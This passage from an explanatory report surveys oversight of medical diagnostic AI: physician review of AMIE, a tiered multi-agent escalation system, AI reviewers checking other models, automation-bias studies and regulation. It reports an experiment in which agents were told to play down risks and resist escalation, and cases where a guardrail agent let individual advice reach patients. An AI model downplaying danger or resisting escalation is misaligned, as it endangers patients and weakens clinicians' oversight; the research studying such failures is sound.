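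Many errors also got through. The graders judged the reviewer's final decision appropriate in only half of AMIE's cases. When they judged it inappropriate, the reason was usually that the reviewer had not edited the note properly. Reviewers approved 56 of AMIE's 60 messages, but an automatic rater marked the leading diagnosis as correct in only 49 cases, so at least seven approved cases probably had a wrong leading diagnosis, though the right one was usually further down the list. The guardrail agent let individual advice through in six conversations, and a later review cannot undo that because the patient has already read it.

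Reviewing a case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. A physician with time for 30 consultations could therefore review about 50 cases. If many cases arrived together, they could still queue, as the cars that needed remote assistance did during the San Francisco blackout.

Other experiments also raise doubts about how much a physician adds to a strong system. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a 2026 randomized trial in which physicians used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements led to better diagnoses than conventional resources did, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone. The argument for review therefore depends more on whether physicians catch dangerous errors than on whether they improve average accuracy.

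### The first real patients

Li, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE with 100 real patients before urgent-care visits, in a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. AMIE took each patient's history and presented possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss at the visit. The study had no comparison group, so it can show that such interviews are workable in a clinic but not that they improve care. It also did not test Vedadi and colleagues' proposal that patients receive no diagnosis until a physician has approved one.

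The number of patients limits what the study can show about rare harm. By the rule of three, even if 100 visits passed without a harmful error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) therefore presents the work as a step towards assessment in practice.

### Sending only some cases to a person

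A physician who reviews every case has little time for the difficult ones. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, let AI agents do most of the reviewing and pass some cases upwards. A recruiting agent picks the medical roles that a case needs, such as nurse or cardiologist, and a routing agent assigns them to three tiers. Each agent reports a risk level from low to critical, its confidence, its reasons, and a flag ηᵢ that equals 1 if it wants to escalate. The agents in a tier can also agree on a shared flag, η. A case moves from tier t to tier t + 1 if

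(ηᵢ = 1 for at least one agent i, or η = 1) and tier t + 1 accepts the case.

A single agent can request escalation, but the higher tier can refuse and return the case with comments. The agents can also call a clinician. They often did so when their confidence was above 0.90 and they rated the risk as high or critical, so clinicians received cases the agents rated as dangerous more often than cases in which the agents had low confidence.

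This rule does not help when no agent recognizes the danger. If the first tier had received the summary of the man with the enlarged aorta, it would have taken the case for an ordinary kidney stone and had no reason to flag it. Kim and colleagues tested a related weakness by telling some agents to play down risks and resist escalation. Safety scores fell as the number of such agents grew, but stayed above those of two other multi-agent systems.

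The tiered system beat its strongest rivals on four of five safety tests, by up to 8.2%. On a medical triage test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 62.0%, and the best alternative scored 57.1%. These tests mostly cover harmful requests, ethics and manipulation. The triage test measures whether a choice about scarce resources matches a given ethical attribute. The results therefore don't show that the system catches wrong diagnoses.

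Kim and colleagues also removed or rearranged parts of the system:

- Adapting the tiers to the case raised safety by more than 3.2% compared with putting every agent in the same tier.
- Removing the three first-tier agents did the most harm, and removing the single third-tier agent did the least. The comparison is uneven, since it sets three agents against one.
- Putting the strongest models in the first tier worked almost as well as using them everywhere. This makes sense if most cases never go further.

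In a separate study, feedback from clinicians raised the agents' triage accuracy from 40% to 60%, a much larger gain than reviewers brought to AMIE's diagnoses. The tasks differ, and the agents also started from a much lower score than AMIE, so the clinicians had more to correct.

### Can one model check another?

In the main comparison, the agents in all three tiers ran on the same model and differed mainly in their instructions. Separate agents still did better on the triage test than a single agent that played every role, which scored 55.1%. Review by a second agent can therefore help even when both agents run on the same model, but their errors are not independent. As with diagnostic agents that vote, a second reviewer adds no protection against errors that the first also misses.

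Using models from different companies does not fully solve the problem. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google judge the same medical answers. All four models agreed that 31 of the answers were appropriate. The stricter of two clinicians accepted only 74% of these and the more lenient one 84%, so unanimous approval was a weak guarantee. Disagreement among the models was a useful warning, since the stricter clinician accepted at most a third of the answers that divided them.

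*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) recommends treating a later agent as a second opinion only if it goes back to the source material and adds something, such as new evidence or a challenge to an unsupported claim. A reviewing agent in a hospital would therefore need access to the patient's record, because if it read only the earlier agent's summary, it would depend on the agent it was supposed to check.

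### How often physicians follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Dratsch and colleagues measured it by asking 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

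| Experience | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. These figures may not apply in a clinic, where the share of wrong suggestions would differ and a radiologist would know that a real patient depended on the answer.

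Physicians trained in the use of AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions with serious errors planted in them. The second group's diagnostic reasoning was significantly worse. Patel, in the newsletter AI-Rx, puts the second group 14 percentage points below the first group's 84.9% and attributes the difference to exposure to AI. But both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial measured the effect of the errors.

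*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which inaccurate advice made clinicians less accurate whether or not it supposedly came from a machine. The AI agents tested in the paper did respond to the supposed source, though that comparison was less clean. An AI reviewer might therefore check a finding less carefully because of who supposedly sent it.

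When experts revise their assessments after seeing an AI's advice, they can introduce more errors than they correct. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images and then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, the advice moved their estimate across an important threshold, which corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

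Building a system to work in several steps may also raise physicians' trust in it without making them much better at rejecting its errors. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared physicians' reactions to OpenAI's o3 with and without such an agentic design. Distrust of correct output was 52.9% without the agentic design and 4.6% with it, while over-reliance on wrong output was similar, at 27.4% without it and 23.9% with it.

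### Sources that persuade

One possible remedy is a display that links each answer to its sources, so that the physician can check them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested such a display with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician first answered 16 questions alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with its citations, judged whether any citation supported it, and could change their own answer.

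Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI's help corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones. But the physicians' judgement of the citations affected good and bad advice in opposite ways:

| | No citation seemed to support the AI | A citation seemed to support the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: physician adopted the AI's answer | 34.0% | 76.9% |
| Physician right, AI wrong: physician kept the right answer | 92.0% | 34.8% |

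The second row covers only 48 decisions, so its percentages are imprecise. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign the citations at random, so wrong answers with plausible sources may have been harder to recognize even without those sources. Still, the physicians were actively checking the evidence, and in 15 of 23 cases they abandoned a right answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

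A simple calculation shows when such advice does more good than harm. Suppose a physician working alone is right 70% of the time, and the AI is right with probability q, independently of the physician. In the study as a whole, physicians adopted right advice in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong, and gave in to wrong advice in 35.4% of the cases where they had been right. The advice helps if

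0.3 × q × 0.643 > 0.7 × (1 − q) × 0.354,

which means that q must be above 56%. When a citation seems supportive, physicians change their minds more readily in both directions, and the threshold rises to 66%. The system was right on 92.9% of the questions where most physicians saw support, so its citations were useful on average. The danger lies in the harder cases, where a system may be wrong more often and still find sources that look relevant.

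### Agreement, dissent and confidence on the screen

A physician reviewing a team of agents may also find that they all agree. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested a display that split an AI's advice into the separate conclusions behind it. Participants relied on the AI more when these conclusions agreed, although agreement in the experiment did not indicate whether the AI was right. Showing conflicts had no effect.

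*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found similar pressure from panels of three or five AI advisers on tasks outside medicine, such as predicting whether an offender would reoffend. People changed their answers most often when the panel was unanimous. On some tasks this improved their accuracy, because the panel was often right. Visible disagreement among the advisers made people less willing to follow the majority but did not reliably improve their decisions.

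The closest evidence from clinicians comes from *CHORAL* (2026), which describes a team of agents that interprets health data collected by patients. Clinicians found the team's output more helpful for recognizing alternative interpretations than a comparison system's output. But the two systems differed in several ways, and the clinicians' ratings of how well each one supported them do not establish that they caught more errors. *CHORAL* also warns against treating agreement among its agents as independent confirmation, because they all run on the same model.

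Some evidence supports showing physicians when agents disagree, but mainly as a signal that someone should look again. A screen could help by stating what each agent examined. A physician would give less weight to agreement among three agents after seeing that only one of them had opened the scan.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that written explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. This is a reason to design displays that make checking quicker, for example by linking to the exact line of a laboratory report. AMIE's screen includes a transcript for this purpose, but Vedadi and colleagues did not compare it with a screen without one.

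We don't yet know whether showing physicians an AI's uncertainty helps them review its work. In a trial listed by DecenTrialz, some physicians see ChatGPT's recommendations with its general diagnostic accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case, while others see only the recommendations. Half of the cases contain deliberate errors. Even if the colours help, they can mislead physicians when agents are confident because they lack the decisive fact, as many groups were in the hidden-profile tests.

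### What regulators required by December 2026

The European Union had adopted a rule on human review that did not yet apply. Article 14 of its AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this and the other requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

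According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, most medical devices that use AI will count as high-risk because device law already requires an outside body to assess them. Their makers will have to comply with both device law and the rules for high-risk AI, although the European Commission may remove duplicate requirements. Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt from the AI rules until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

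In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 can exempt software that advises health professionals if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely primarily on them. An agent that summarizes written records might qualify. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients or analyzes medical images, such as an agent that reads chest scans. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who could inspect the basis for an answer still gave up right answers for wrong ones, which casts doubt on the reasoning behind the exemption.

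In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which cover software with a medical purpose. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarizes the advice that an expert commission published on 10 September. The commission recommends that new AI models start under close supervision, like learner drivers, and gain fuller authorization as their performance is proven. It also recommends continuous monitoring of devices in use and stronger powers for the regulator. The government had not responded when the commission published its advice.

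The commission also recognized that clinicians could become a "liability sink" for failures they cannot realistically manage, according to Medical Protection, an organization quoted in Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*. ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) similarly warns that a person can remain responsible on paper for a decision the system has already made. The physicians who approved 56 of AMIE's 60 messages had the time and the authority to refuse, but a physician with a full queue might not have the time.

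None of these rules sets specific requirements for how several clinical agents exchange information. The EU regulation mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the kinds of system an assessment body is qualified to examine. The British commission proposed that agents demonstrate their ability over time before taking on more complex work, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review*. That proposal addresses how much an agent may do, but not how it hands a case to the next agent.

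Regulators instead look at the product as a whole. If one company sells a complete diagnostic chain, assessors can detect facts lost along the way by testing the chain from start to finish and checking its final diagnoses. If a hospital connects separately approved agents from several companies, it is less clear who has to test the connections.
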